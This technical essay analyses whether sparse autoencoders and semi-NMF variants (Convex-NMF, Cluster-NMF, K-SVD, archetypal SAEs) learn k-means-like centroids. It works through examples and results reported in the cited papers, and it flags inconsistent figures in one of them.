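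The signs of the data matter because the coefficients must be nonnegative. If x and u are both nonnegative, the best coefficient, x·u, is too. With signed data, a point may be at an obtuse angle to every direction. Its best code is then all zeros, and its error is its full squared length, ‖x‖². A point must also join the direction with the largest x·u, not the largest (x·u)², because the square can be large for a direction pointing the opposite way.

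Fernsel and Maaß find that zero codes can also appear with nonnegative data if one adds a penalty on the total size of the codes, like the one in ReLU SAE training. A point gets a zero code when its inner product with the learned vector is less than half the weight of the penalty.

Even with signed data, each learned direction in the best solution is the leading singular direction of the points that use it. For nonnegative data, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the leading singular vectors of a cluster can have nonnegative entries, so every point in it gets an allowed coefficient. This can fail for signed data, as with the points 1 and −1 in the last section, one of which would need a negative coefficient. But the points that use a direction are only those with nonzero codes. Their coefficients are strictly positive, so any sufficiently small change to them is still allowed. The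 best coefficients must therefore be a local maximum of ‖Xₖg‖² among all vectors g of length one, where Xₖ now contains only these points. The only local maxima of this expression are leading singular vectors.

### The choice of origin

Shifting every point by the same vector t does not change the k-means clusters, because the centroids also shift by t and all distances stay the same. Clustering by direction depends on angles measured from the origin, and a shift changes those angles.

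The missing condition accounts for this difference. With F = XG, the matrix of errors is X(I − GGᵀ). Adding t to every column of X changes it to

X(I − GGᵀ) + t(1 − GGᵀ1)ᵀ.

For k-means codes, GGᵀ1 = 1 and the second term vanishes. For other orthonormal codes it does not.

The four points show how much the origin can matter. Their mean is (2.75, 2.75). Subtracting it moves (1, 0) to (−1.75, −2.75) and (10, 0) to (7.25, −2.75), so two points that lay in the same direction are now about 102° apart. The best solution for clustering by direction now gives each long point its own direction and both short points a code of zero, and its error rises from 0 to 21.25. K-means still finds the same clusters, with an error of 61.3.

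Semi-NMF without orthogonality depends on the origin too. Ding and colleagues added a constant to every entry of signed data to make it nonnegative, and the share of points that semi-NMF clustered correctly fell from 0.590 to 0.503 on the Wave data set. It also fell on the other data set they tried. They concluded that shifting the data is not a satisfactory alternative to methods that accept signed data.

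Some data have a natural origin. For word counts, it is a document with no words, and for images of reflected light, it is a pixel that reflects none. Pompili and colleagues use these two kinds of data as their main examples. The word counts of two documents on the same topic are roughly multiples of each other, and so are the spectra of one material in bright and dim light. For data without an obvious zero, the origin is part of the model, and an SAE learns its own as the decoder bias.

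### Mean or singular direction

When each point uses only one column of F, the constraint on the size of the coefficient determines that column. If the codes are one-hot, fₖ is the mean of its cluster. In the orthonormal scaling, the nonzero entries in column k of G all equal 1/√nₖ, so F = XG makes fₖ equal to √nₖ times the mean, and dividing by √nₖ recovers the mean.

If the codes are one-sparse, fₖ is a multiple of the leading singular direction uₖ of the points that use it. By the formula F = XG, fₖ is still a weighted sum of those points, but the weights are proportional to xᵢ·uₖ, so long points close to that direction get the most weight. Fernsel and Maaß remark that a cluster's centroid can therefore no longer be computed by simply averaging its points, because the formula also includes the codes. As in semi-NMF generally, the length of fₖ is arbitrary.

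The mean and the singular direction can still be close. For a cluster with mean m and covariance matrix S, which measures the spread of its points around m,

XₖXₖᵀ = nₖ(mmᵀ + S),

and the leading singular direction is the leading eigenvector of this matrix. If S is small compared with ‖m‖², the first term dominates and the direction is nearly that of the mean. If the spread is the same in every direction, the two agree exactly. A compact cluster far from the origin will therefore give almost the same direction under either constraint. The two separate when a cluster is stretched out and close to the origin, as with the ten points above, where they were 20° apart.

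The codes can differ even when the directions agree. In the four-point example, the mean and the singular direction on each axis point the same way, but representing the points by their means gives a total squared error of 81, while using a separate coefficient for each point reduces the error to zero. A learned vector that points towards a cluster's mean is therefore weak evidence that a method treats the cluster as k-means would. One also has to check whether the coefficients within the cluster are roughly equal.

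## Are the learned vectors still centroids when the codes are dense?

When the codes are dense (most of their entries are nonzero), the learned vectors are usually not centroids, and the data often don't determine them. The only constraint semi-NMF keeps on the codes is nonnegativity, which is weak.

### Nonnegative codes cost at most one extra vector

Take any exact factorization X = UVᵀ, where U has r columns u₁, …, u_r and V may have entries of either sign. The SVD supplies one whenever X has rank r. Now add a constant c to every entry of V, large enough that none is negative. This adds c(u₁ + … + u_r) to every reconstructed point. One more vector, −(u₁ + … + u_r), with coefficient c for every point, cancels the addition:

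xᵢ = Σₖ (vᵢₖ + c)uₖ + c(−Σₖ uₖ).

All the coefficients are now nonnegative, so this is an exact semi-NMF with r + 1 columns. For example, a single vector u₁ = 1 reproduces the points 1 and −1 with coefficients 1 and −1. With c = 1, the vectors are 1 and −1, and the two points have codes (2, 1) and (0, 1).

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove the same result with a different c for each point. They use the smallest shift that works, which leaves at least one zero in every code. Applied to the SVD with K − 1 columns, the construction bounds the error of semi-NMF from above, while the order of errors derived earlier bounds it from below:

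SVD with K columns ≤ semi-NMF with K columns ≤ SVD with K − 1 columns.

Requiring nonnegative codes therefore costs no more than giving up one column of the SVD, a method that makes no reference to clusters.

Gillis and Kumar show that r columns suffice, without the extra one, exactly when all the nonzero points lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Nonnegative data always meet this condition. For most nonnegative matrices, the best semi-NMF is a simple transformation of the SVD with the same K, so Gillis and Kumar question whether it makes sense to apply semi-NMF to such data. Centred data never meet the condition, because points that sum to zero cannot all lie on one side.

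Data in p dimensions have rank at most p, so p + 1 vectors are always enough for an exact fit, rather than the 2p in the first section's example. A semi-NMF with as many vectors as a typical SAE can therefore reach zero error whether or not the data contain clusters. Gillis and Kumar illustrate this with points in a plane, which always fit inside a large enough triangle whose corners can serve as the learned vectors.

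### Many sets of vectors fit equally well

The vectors can be ambiguous even when K is too small for this construction. In the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce every point (x, y) with nonnegative coordinates, using the code (x, y). The vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reproduce the same points with the code

((2x + y)/3, (x + 2y)/3).

In the last section, clustering by direction fitted the points (1, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10) with one vector along each axis. The second pair of vectors fits them just as well, but it gives (10, 0) the dense code (6.67, 3.33), and neither vector points towards any of the data.

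The general rule is that the vectors can always move apart. If a point equals gf₁ + hf₂, it also equals

g(f₁ − εf₂) + (h + εg)f₂,

and for positive ε the coefficients stay nonnegative. Moving the vectors closer together works only until some coefficient reaches zero. The nonnegative combinations of the vectors form a cone, which has to contain the reconstructed points but can be wider than they require. Ordinary NMF also has an outer limit. Donoho and Stodden describe it as the search for a cone that contains the data and lies within the positive orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative. They show that only one cone satisfies both conditions if the data are spread across the faces of the orthant in the right way. For the four points above, NMF must choose the axes. Semi-NMF lets F have negative entries, which removes the limit.

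Sometimes no best solution exists, and the vectors keep moving apart as the fit improves. Gillis and Kumar give the example of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) with K = 2. The vectors (1, δ) and (−1, δ) fit these points with an error of 2δ², so moving δ toward 0 always improves the fit, but at δ = 0 no combination of the vectors gives the third point. As δ shrinks, the vectors become nearly opposite and the third point's coefficients, 1/(2δ), grow without limit. Gillis and Kumar expect such cases to be rare.

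Centroids may not be among the exact solutions. If two clusters lie in the positive quadrant, some of their points normally fall outside the cone between the two centroids, so an exact fit needs two vectors with a wider angle between them. Three centroids that surround the origin can reproduce every point in the plane, but so can any other three vectors that surround it.

Requiring each code to sum to one doesn't make the learned vectors unique, since a triangle that has them as corners and encloses the data can still be enlarged. Arora and colleagues study a related model, in which the inner products between codes must match given similarities between points. That model also has many equally good solutions, related by rotations of the codes. The cluster labels can be more stable than the codes. With two clusters, the labels are always unique. With three, they are unique if no rotation can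 move a point across a cluster boundary without making another point's code invalid.

In the four-point example, the axes and the wide pair fit equally well, but a penalty on the size of the codes, as in ReLU SAE training, would favour the axes. If all vectors have length one, the coefficients for the wide pair sum to √5 ≈ 2.24 times the sum for the axes.

### The evidence from the semi-NMF paper

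Ding and colleagues compared the learned vectors with k-means centroids in an example with seven data points. They scaled all vectors to length one and measured the distance between the matrix of learned vectors and the matrix of centroids. It was 0.53 for semi-NMF and 0.08 for Convex-NMF, a variant that builds its vectors from data points. Calculated from the printed entries, the angles between the learned vectors and their centroids are about 19° and 24° for semi-NMF, and about 3° and 4° for Convex-NMF.

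All 14 entries of the semi-NMF codes in this illustration are positive, so one could tilt either vector slightly in either direction without changing the fit. The distance of 0.53 therefore depends on which solution the algorithm happened to return. The Convex-NMF codes also pass the test from the end of the last section, that coefficients within a cluster should be roughly equal. They range from 0.29 to 0.31 in one cluster and from 0.27 to 0.36 in the other, and each point's coefficient on the other cluster's vector is close to zero.

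However, the printed centroids do not match the printed data. Averaging the first three columns of the data matrix and scaling the result to length one gives (0.27, 0.41, 0.55, 0.56, −0.38), while the printed centroid is (0.29, 0.45, 0.59, 0.46, −0.41). The second centroid is also off, by up to 0.10 in one coordinate. With the recomputed centroids, the distances become 0.61 and 0.18, so Convex-NMF is still much closer, but the exact distances are unreliable.

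Ding and colleagues also generated four two-dimensional data sets with three clusters each. The semi-NMF vectors tended to lie far from the centroids, while the Convex-NMF vectors were almost always inside the clusters. Semi-NMF can fit any data in a plane exactly with three vectors, so it could minimize its error without placing them near the clusters.

They then used seven data sets with known classes, five of text and two of numerical data with mixed signs. To measure accuracy, they matched clusters to classes so that as many points as possible agreed, then calculated the share that did. They counted a code entry as zero if it was below a thousandth of its column's average. The results are averages over ten runs.

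| Data set | Classes | K-means accuracy | Semi-NMF accuracy | Convex-NMF accuracy | Nonzero entries, semi-NMF | Nonzero entries, Convex-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 10 | 0.445 | 0.487 | 0.479 | 97.2% | 61.5% |
| URCS | 4 | 0.425 | 0.563 | 0.534 | 96.9% | 64.5% |
| WebKB4 | 4 | 0.389 | 0.438 | 0.436 | 99.9% | 59.8% |
| Log | 9 | 0.688 | 0.739 | 0.726 | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| WebAce | 20 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.409 | 95.4% | 64.3% |
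| Ionosphere | 2 | 0.422 | 0.595 | 0.547 | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| Wave | 2 | 0.502 | 0.590 | 0.574 | 97.5% | 48.6% |

Semi-NMF codes are dense in practice, with between 82% and 99.9% of their entries nonzero. Convex-NMF codes are sparser, but on WebAce they still use about 13 of the 20 vectors for an average document.

Ding and colleagues report, as their principal empirical result, that every factorization method is more accurate than k-means on every data set. They attribute this to the factorizations' flexibility, since k-means works best for round clusters. As an illustration, they placed 200 points in two parallel rods of length 1, with axes 0.3 apart. NMF separated the rods well, but k-means did not. Accuracy does not measure how close the learned vectors are to centroids, however. Semi-NMF is more accurate than Convex-NMF on all seven data sets, even though the Convex-NMF vectors are closer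 to centroids in the examples above.

The table's k-means accuracy of 0.4217 on Ionosphere is impossible. With two clusters and two classes, if one way of matching them is right for a share a of the points, the other is right for 1 − a, so the better of the two must score at least 0.5. For the same data set, before it is shifted to make it nonnegative, the text gives accuracies of 0.729 for semi-NMF and 0.6877 for Convex-NMF, but the table gives 0.5947 and 0.5470. The text and table do agree for Wave. All of these numbers come from a draft dated 24 October 2008. They should be checked against the journal version by Ding and colleagues before being cited, and the Ionosphere results should not be used as evidence until then.

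### Building the vectors out of data points

Convex-NMF restricts F instead of G. Each learned vector must be a convex combination of the data points, which is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one:

F = XW, with W ≥ 0 and G ≥ 0.

The algorithm only needs to enforce W ≥ 0, because any column of W can be rescaled to sum to one if the codes are rescaled to compensate. Like semi-NMF, it starts from the k-means solution and improves G and W in turn by multiplicative updates. In the seven-point illustration, the restriction raised the residual from 0.279 to 0.309.

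Türkmen writes that this constraint captures the notion of a centroid better. It still allows much more than centroids, since a single data point and any mixture of points from different clusters are both convex combinations. The points with large weights in fₖ also don't have to be the ones whose codes use fₖ.

Cluster-NMF adds this requirement. If the codes say how strongly each point belongs to each cluster, the natural centroid is the average of the points weighted by column k of G:

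fₖ = Σᵢ gᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢₖ.

Rescaling the columns of G turns the factorization into X ≈ XGGᵀ, which leaves only G to learn. The formula for fₖ gives the ordinary cluster average when the codes are one-hot, but when they are dense, every point contributes to every vector.

The points 1, 2, 6 and 9 show how much each method leaves open. For K = 1:

| Method | Best learned vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
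| K-means | 4.5 | 41 |
| Cluster-NMF | 6.78 | 0 |
| Convex-NMF | Any value from 1 to 9 | 0 |
| Semi-NMF | Any positive value | 0 |

In Cluster-NMF, an exact fit requires codes proportional to the points themselves. This fixes the learned vector at the weighted average (1 + 4 + 36 + 81)/18 ≈ 6.78, which is not the mean. A learned vector can therefore be a weighted average of data points without being the average of a cluster.

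Ding and colleagues argue that Convex-NMF also tends to produce sparse codes, which would bring it closer to clustering. Their main argument covers the idealised case where the data points are mutually perpendicular and equally long. The error is then proportional to ‖I − WGᵀ‖², and their lemma gives the solution as W = G with K columns of the identity matrix. But any W = G with nonnegative orthonormal columns does equally well. For two points and K = 1, setting both W and G to either (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71) leaves an error of 1. This wider set of solutions strengthens their argument, because each point's code still has at most one nonzero entry and the set includes the rescaled k-means labels. However, real data sets usually have more points than dimensions, so their points can't all be perpendicular.

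They also observe that Convex-NMF, a special case of semi-NMF, has more parameters than semi-NMF when n > p, and infer that some of the parameters must be zero. This doesn't follow, because with more points than dimensions, many different W give the same F, so the extra parameters can be redundant without any of them being zero.

The effect of the constraint on F also depends on the origin, and for centred data the constraint does not change the best possible fit. Centred points sum to zero, so −x₁ equals the sum of all the other points. One can therefore replace a negative weight on x₁ with positive weights on the rest, so every vector in the span of the data is a nonnegative combination of data points. The best semi-NMF vectors lie in that span, so Convex-NMF can reach the same error with the same directions. If the weights must sum to one, the columns of F become shorter and the codes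 grow to compensate. If Convex-NMF finds centroid-like vectors in centred data, the reason must be its starting point or its updates. The constraint could raise the error on the seven-point data because those data are not centred (their fourth coordinate is always positive).

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues brought the same idea to SAEs. They were concerned that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn quite different decoder columns. They paired the columns of two trained SAEs to make the average cosine between partners as high as possible, and called that average the stability. For TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2, it was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that a new run replaces half the concepts. It could also mean that every column is about 60° from its partner.

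Their Archetypal SAE (A-SAE) requires each decoder column to be a convex combination of data points, as in Convex-NMF. With hundreds of millions of tokens, learning one weight per token for every column is impractical. They therefore ran k-means on the activations first, reduced them to 32,000 centroids, and let the SAE combine only these. Among the ways they tried of condensing the data, k-means was the most reliable. Because centroids miss the extreme points of the data, they also developed a relaxed version (RA-SAE), which adds a small correction to each column:

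F = CW + Λ.

The columns of C are the fixed k-means centroids. Each column of W holds nonnegative weights that sum to one, and Λ is the correction, whose size is bounded. Training adjusts W, Λ and the encoder. The constraint applies only to the decoder, so it works with any activation function.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on DINOv2 with K = 2,000 and codes that were 90% zeros. In the last column, a lower score means the learned vectors are closer to real data points.

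| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

As in the seven-point illustration, Convex-NMF keeps its vectors near the data, unlike semi-NMF. RA-SAE also keeps its vectors near the data, and it explains almost as much variance as the ordinary TopK SAE.

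Semi-NMF falls well short of an exact fit here, although 2,000 vectors are more than enough for one in 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues trained it with a sparsity penalty on the codes, so sparsity and optimisation limited the fit. The penalty may also explain semi-NMF's high stability, because it favours some equally good solutions over others.

The reason for RA-SAE's stability is less clear. Fel and colleagues credit the geometric constraint, but they also standardised the activations. If this subtracted the mean of each coordinate, as standardising normally does, the argument about centred data applies, and the constraint excludes no direction that the centroids span. It only makes some vectors short. Another possible explanation is the initialisation. In their published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix, so each decoder column begins at one of the centroids, and runs that share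 C begin with the same decoder. The learned columns are also concentrated in fewer directions, which makes them easier to match between runs. Their stable rank, a measure of how many directions they effectively occupy, is 5.9, compared with 141.6 for the TopK SAE. To separate these explanations, one could start an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centroids and measure its stability.

Fel and colleagues built the k-means centroids into this design, so their presence is not evidence that ordinary SAEs learn centroids. Even an A-SAE column is close to a single centroid only if most of its weight stays on that centroid. A column that averages centroids from unrelated clusters is not the mean of any one cluster.

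In another test, Fel and colleagues built images from four different objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and measured how well the best single latent detected each object. On DINOv2 activations, accuracy was 0.768 for k-means, 0.765 for Convex-NMF, 0.814 for the TopK SAE, 0.830 for semi-NMF and 0.948 for A-SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the size of the set, so k-means and Convex-NMF may have detected little. K-means is at a disadvantage because a one-hot code cannot represent four objects at once. But Convex-NMF can mix its vectors, and they come from the same region as A-SAE's, so having vectors close to the data was not enough to identify the objects.

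## What do the learned vectors become when several may be active at once?

When several columns of F can contribute to the same data point, a column need not resemble the points that use it. It is the change in the reconstruction when its coefficient rises by one and the others stay fixed, which statisticians call a regression coefficient. How far the column is from the average of the points that use it depends on which columns tend to be active together.

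### From averages to regression coefficients

For fixed codes, the best F is still

F = XG(GᵀG)⁻¹.

The entry of GᵀG in row k and column l is Σᵢ gᵢₖgᵢₗ, the overlap between columns k and l. If no point uses two columns, all the overlaps are zero, GᵀG is diagonal, and the formula separates into

fₖ = Σᵢ gᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢₖ².

This is a weighted average of the points that use column k, up to scale.

If columns overlap, the inverse mixes them. Let rₖ be what remains of column k of G after subtracting its best approximation by a linear combination of the other columns. Then

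fₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢₖ².

The formula is the same as before, with the remainder r in place of g. But r can have negative entries, so some points can enter with a minus sign. It can also be nonzero for points where gᵢₖ is zero, so a column can depend on points whose reconstructions don't include it.

Overlap is large in semi-NMF. Ding and colleagues measured it by the average cosine between pairs of columns of G, which would be 0 for orthogonal codes. The average was between 0.55 and 0.78 on their data sets, excluding Ionosphere, whose figures are unreliable. In the extreme case where two columns of G are identical, their effects cannot be separated using the data, and GᵀG has no inverse. Ding and colleagues then use the pseudoinverse, which gives each of the two columns half of the joint effect.

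If training reaches a point where the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder weights is zero, the SAE's decoder satisfies the same equation, with the bias subtracted from X. A constraint on the lengths of the decoder's columns can prevent training from reaching such a point.

### Three points and two columns

Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the data be u, v and u + v. These are the three points used earlier to compare the errors of different kinds of codes. For K = 2, the best columns are:

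| Codes | First column | Second column | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | u + 0.5v | v | 0.50 |
| One active, free coefficient (s = 1) | 0.85u + 0.53v | v | 0.38 |
| Two active (s = 2) | u | v | 0 |

With s = 1, the point u + v must share a column with either u or v. The table shows the solutions that group it with u, and grouping it with v gives their mirror images. The first columns of the two one-active solutions in the table are only about 5° apart.

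With s = 2, the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the fit is exact. The first column of G is (1, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves the remainder (1, −½, ½), whose squares add up to 3/2, so

f₁ = ⅔u − ⅓v + ⅓(u + v) = u.

The point v does not use f₁, but it enters the formula for f₁ with a negative weight, which cancels the v contained in u + v. The average of the two points that use f₁ is u + 0.5v, about 27° away from u. Replacing both columns with such averages while keeping the codes would reconstruct the point u + v as 1.5u + 1.5v. The total error would be 1, twice that of k-means.

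A regression coefficient need not lie near any data point. If u were missing from the data, the same codes for the other two points, v and u + v, would still give f₁ = (u + v) − v = u.

Because K is 2, allowing two active columns imposes no restriction, and wider pairs of vectors also fit these points, as the last section showed. With nonnegative codes, u and v are the only pair, up to scale, that fits the points exactly using just four nonzero coefficients in total. With signed codes, u and u + v would do equally well, since v = (u + v) − u. Sparsity and nonnegativity are therefore both needed to determine the columns in this example.

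With K = 3 and s = 1, each of the three points gets its own column and the error is zero. The column for u + v is now the centroid of a cluster, even though the point is the sum of the other two. With K = 3 and s = 2, u + v can be coded exactly either as a sum of the first two columns or by its own column. The squared error is the same, but a penalty on the total size of the codes favours the dedicated column. If all columns have length one, the coefficients add up to 2 for the sum and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the dedicated column. A method that may combine columns can therefore still learn a column for a combination if it has more columns than it needs.

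### How many columns do combinations need?

Giving each combination of attribute values its own column can require far more columns than giving each value its own. Suppose each data point has three attributes with ten possible values each, and the point is the sum of one vector for each of its three values. There are 1,000 combinations, so an exact fit with one-hot codes requires 1,000 centroids. With three columns active per point, 30 columns are enough, one for each value. With two active (s = 2), an intermediate solution uses 110 columns, one for each of the 100 pairs of values of the first two attributes and one for each of the ten values of the third.

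K-means with only 30 centroids would miss much of the data's structure. It could, for instance, separate all ten values of the first attribute and sort the values of the second into three groups. If the 30 value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and every combination is equally common, this clustering explains 41% of the variance, while the 30 additive columns explain all of it.

Norouzi and Fleet (2013) used this kind of saving to extend k-means. Ordinary k-means has to store every centre and compare points with all of them, which limits how many centres are practical. Norouzi and Fleet build each centre by combining shared parts, so the number of available centres grows faster than the number of parameters and can reach billions or trillions. Each point still belongs to one centre.

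The saving in columns depends on the attributes' vectors adding when the attributes occur together. Suppose that in the three-point example the combined point were u + v + w, where w is perpendicular to both u and v and appears only when both attributes are present. With two columns and the same codes, least squares gives f₁ = u + ⅓w and f₂ = v + ⅓w. Each column then contains a third of w, although neither attribute has any of w on its own, and an error of ⅓‖w‖² remains. Removing this error requires a third column, either for w alone or for the whole combination.

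### Between k-means and sparse coding

Engineers who compress signals have long used methods that lie between one-hot codes and additive mixtures. In vector quantization, a coder replaces each signal with the nearest entry in a codebook, whose entries are usually chosen by k-means. In a variant called gain-shape vector quantization, the coder also stores a coefficient for the chosen entry. The entry gives the signal's shape and the coefficient its size, so this method clusters signals by direction. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) uses a version in which the coefficient can also be negative. Each signal is assigned to the entry with which it has the largest inner product in absolute value, so signals in opposite directions can share an entry.

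Sparse coding then allows several entries per signal. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, describe clustering as an extreme case of it and propose an algorithm that covers the whole range. Like Lloyd's algorithm, K-SVD alternates between two steps:

1. Find a code for every point with at most s nonzero coefficients. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so this step uses an approximate search.
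2. Go through the columns one at a time. For column k, take the points that use it and subtract everything the other columns contribute to them. Replace fₖ by the leading singular direction of these residuals, and update its coefficients at the same time.

If s = 1, each point uses only one column, so the residuals are the points themselves and K-SVD performs gain-shape quantization. If the single coefficient must also equal 1, the algorithm is exactly k-means.

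| Method | Active per point | Coefficient | Update of a column |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | Fixed at 1 | Mean of its points |
| Gain-shape quantization | 1 | Free | Leading singular direction of its points |
| K-SVD | Up to s | Free | Leading singular direction of its residuals |
| Semi-NMF | Up to K | Nonnegative | Least squares for all columns together |

The three points u, v and u + v show how the residuals move a column away from the direction of its cluster. The best solution for s = 1 has f₁ = 0.85u + 0.53v and f₂ = v. If two columns may be active with nonnegative coefficients, u + v has the exact code 1.18f₁ + 0.38f₂, which lowers the total error from 0.38 to 0.28. To update f₁, K-SVD subtracts 0.38v from u + v, which leaves u + 0.62v. The leading singular direction of u and u + 0.62v is 0.95u + 0.32v, so the angle between f₁ and u falls from 32° to 19°. The same update for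 f₂ then lowers the error to 0.11.

Applying the least-squares formula for F to the same codes would have reached only 0.17, because the formula keeps the coefficients fixed while it changes the columns. Semi-NMF uses this formula, and so does the method of optimal directions, an earlier algorithm for sparse coding. The order of the updates also matters. When Aharon and colleagues updated all columns in parallel from the same old coefficients, the algorithm typically needed more than four times as many iterations and ended at a worse solution. With s = 1 the order makes no difference, because no two columns share a point.

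Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2005), in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, tested whether such an algorithm can find the vectors that generated the data. They used 1,000 synthetic signals in 20 dimensions, each a mixture of seven out of 30 random vectors. K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the vectors when the noise had at most a hundredth of the signal's power.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a variant in which both the codes and the columns are nonnegative. The true columns were 90 small images, showing each of the ten digits in nine positions, and each of the 3,000 training signals mixed five of them in random positive amounts. There are about 44 million ways to choose five images out of 90, so hardly any two signals would have used the same five. There were therefore no clusters of signals made from the same images, and an average over signals would have blurred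 many digits together. The algorithm still recovered the images approximately, with an error of about 7% of the norm of the true matrix without noise and 10% with noise. It helped that they gave the algorithm the correct number of active columns.

### The same method on different data

The learned columns depend on both the permitted values of s and how the data are built. On some data, clustering finds the same directions as an additive method.

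Adding a fourth point at the origin to u, v and u + v makes u and v independent, with each present in half of the points. The overall mean is now 0.5u + 0.5v. The points that contain u still have the average u + 0.5v, but subtracting the overall mean leaves 0.5u, which points exactly along the additive column. Without the fourth point, the same subtraction gives ⅓u − ⅙v, which is tilted about 27° from u, away from v, because u and v are not independent in the three-point data, where a point without u always contains v.

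More generally, suppose that column k is active in a share pₖ of the points, always with coefficient 1, and independently of all other columns. If the columns reconstruct the data exactly, then

(average of the points that use k) − (average of all points) = (1 − pₖ)fₖ.

The other columns contribute equally to both averages, so their contributions cancel. For a column active on 1% of the points, the right side is 0.99fₖ, however many other columns are active. A close match between a column and the centred average of its points is therefore weak evidence that the method is clustering. This comparison can distinguish clustering from a sum of several active columns only when columns are active together more or less often than chance.

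K-means benefits from the same cancellation on small patches of natural images. *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network Derived from Online Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2015) reviews an argument by Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz that explains why. Suppose each data point is a mixture of independent sources, each usually close to zero and occasionally large. Whitening the data (rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance) makes the directions of the sources perpendicular. If K is twice the number of sources, the k-means centroids then lie along these directions and their opposites, so each centroid represents one source even though every point contains several. Roughly speaking, a point joins the centroid of its largest source, and the other sources average out because they are positive as often as negative.

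This may be why the number of active columns in training made little difference in an experiment by Coates and Ng. They learned 1,600 columns from whitened 6 × 6 patches of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes of objects, and gave the resulting codes to a linear classifier. Columns trained with s = 1 gave an accuracy of 71.4% when new patches were coded with one active column and 76.0% with ten. Columns trained with s = 10 gave 70.7% and 75.3%. Coding with ten active columns was clearly better, but training with ten brought no benefit. However, classification accuracy is only an indirect sign that the two sets of columns are similar. Random patches used as columns gave 70.1% and 71.6%, so with one active column, learned columns were barely more accurate than random ones.

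Pehlevan and Chklovskii's network shows the role of the data more directly, because it can produce either clusters or sparse features. They derive it by relaxing k-means. For the rescaled k-means codes H, whose columns are orthonormal, maximising tr(HᵀXᵀXH) is equivalent to minimising ‖XᵀX − HHᵀ‖², since the two differ only by a factor and a constant. Dropping every constraint on H except nonnegativity gives symmetric NMF, in which the codes are chosen so that their inner products match those of the data points as closely as possible.

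The network solves this problem one data point at a time. Unit k has a weight vector wₖ, which it compares with the input, and it inhibits or is inhibited by other units through weights mₖₗ:

gₖ = max(0, wₖ·x − Σₗ mₖₗgₗ), with l ≠ k.

The learning rule sets wₖ to Σᵢ gᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢₖ² over the inputs so far. This is the same formula as for columns without overlap, so wₖ is a weighted average of the inputs, up to scale. The inhibition mₖₗ is the overlap Σᵢ gᵢₖgᵢₗ divided by Σᵢ gᵢₖ². The learning rules for wₖ and mₖₗ use only the activity at the two ends of a connection. Neuroscientists call the rule for wₖ Hebbian, because joint activity strengthens the connection, and the rule for mₖₗ anti-Hebbian, because joint activity strengthens inhibition.

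In the three-point example, the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) match the inner products exactly. They give w₁ = u + 0.5v, w₂ = 0.5u + v and an inhibition of ½ in both directions. For the input u, the first unit receives 1 and the second receives 0.5. The first unit then subtracts 0.5 from the second, which gives the correct code, (1, 0). For u + v, both units receive 1.5 and each subtracts 0.5 from the other, leaving both at 1. The codes are additive even though the weight vectors are averages, because the network corrects for overlap while it computes the codes. Regression makes this correction in the columns of F instead.

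Pehlevan and Chklovskii first gave the network 300 points from three separate round clusters in the plane, and it assigned them to the correct clusters. They then trained a network of 256 units on 50,000 whitened patches of natural images, which have no obvious clusters. The units learned filters for short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to those of cells in the primary visual cortex and to the columns that sparse coding finds. Most units were silent for most patches, although the objective did not penalize the codes as ReLU SAEs do.

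Besides changing the data between the two tests, Pehlevan and Chklovskii changed the learning rate to speed up convergence and raised a penalty from 0.6 to 200, which controls how many units the network recruits. They suggest that the network finds sparse features for the same reason as k-means, but they could check this only numerically. On two-dimensional data with independent sparse coordinates, the weight vectors of four units pointed along the two axes and their opposites. Rotating the data rotated the weight vectors too.

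## Can a sparse autoencoder's encoder carry out the cluster assignment?

The encoder of a TopK SAE with one active latent (s = 1) can exactly carry out the assignment step of clustering by direction. It can also reproduce the boundaries between k-means clusters, but not the fixed coefficient of 1 that k-means uses. With two or more active latents, a single pass through the encoder does not in general find the best code.

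### One active latent

Subtract the decoder bias from every point, so that the bias becomes the origin, and let x be a shifted point. Suppose that the decoder columns d₁, …, d_K have length one. As in clustering by direction, the best nonnegative coefficient for a column d is d·x if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which leaves an error of

‖x‖² − max(0, d·x)².

The best column is therefore the one with the largest d·x. If the encoder is the transposed decoder, with no encoder bias, it computes dₖ·x for every k. TopK then keeps the largest value, and the added ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. This gives both the best column and its best coefficient.

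This is the assignment step of Pompili and colleagues' algorithm, extended to signed data and with the decoder bias as the origin.

No other encoder can reach a lower error with the same decoder. The lowest error a TopK SAE with s = 1 can reach therefore equals the error of clustering by direction with the best choice of origin. In an SAE that reaches this error, each decoder column is the leading singular direction of the points assigned to it.

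The decoder columns need equal lengths because the encoder output both selects a column and sets its coefficient. When lengths vary, the best column d is the one with the largest d·x/‖d‖, but its best coefficient is d·x/‖d‖². One encoder row per column can supply both values only if all columns are equally long. A trained SAE's encoder also may not be the transpose of its decoder. Gao and colleagues initialise it that way, but training then changes the two separately.

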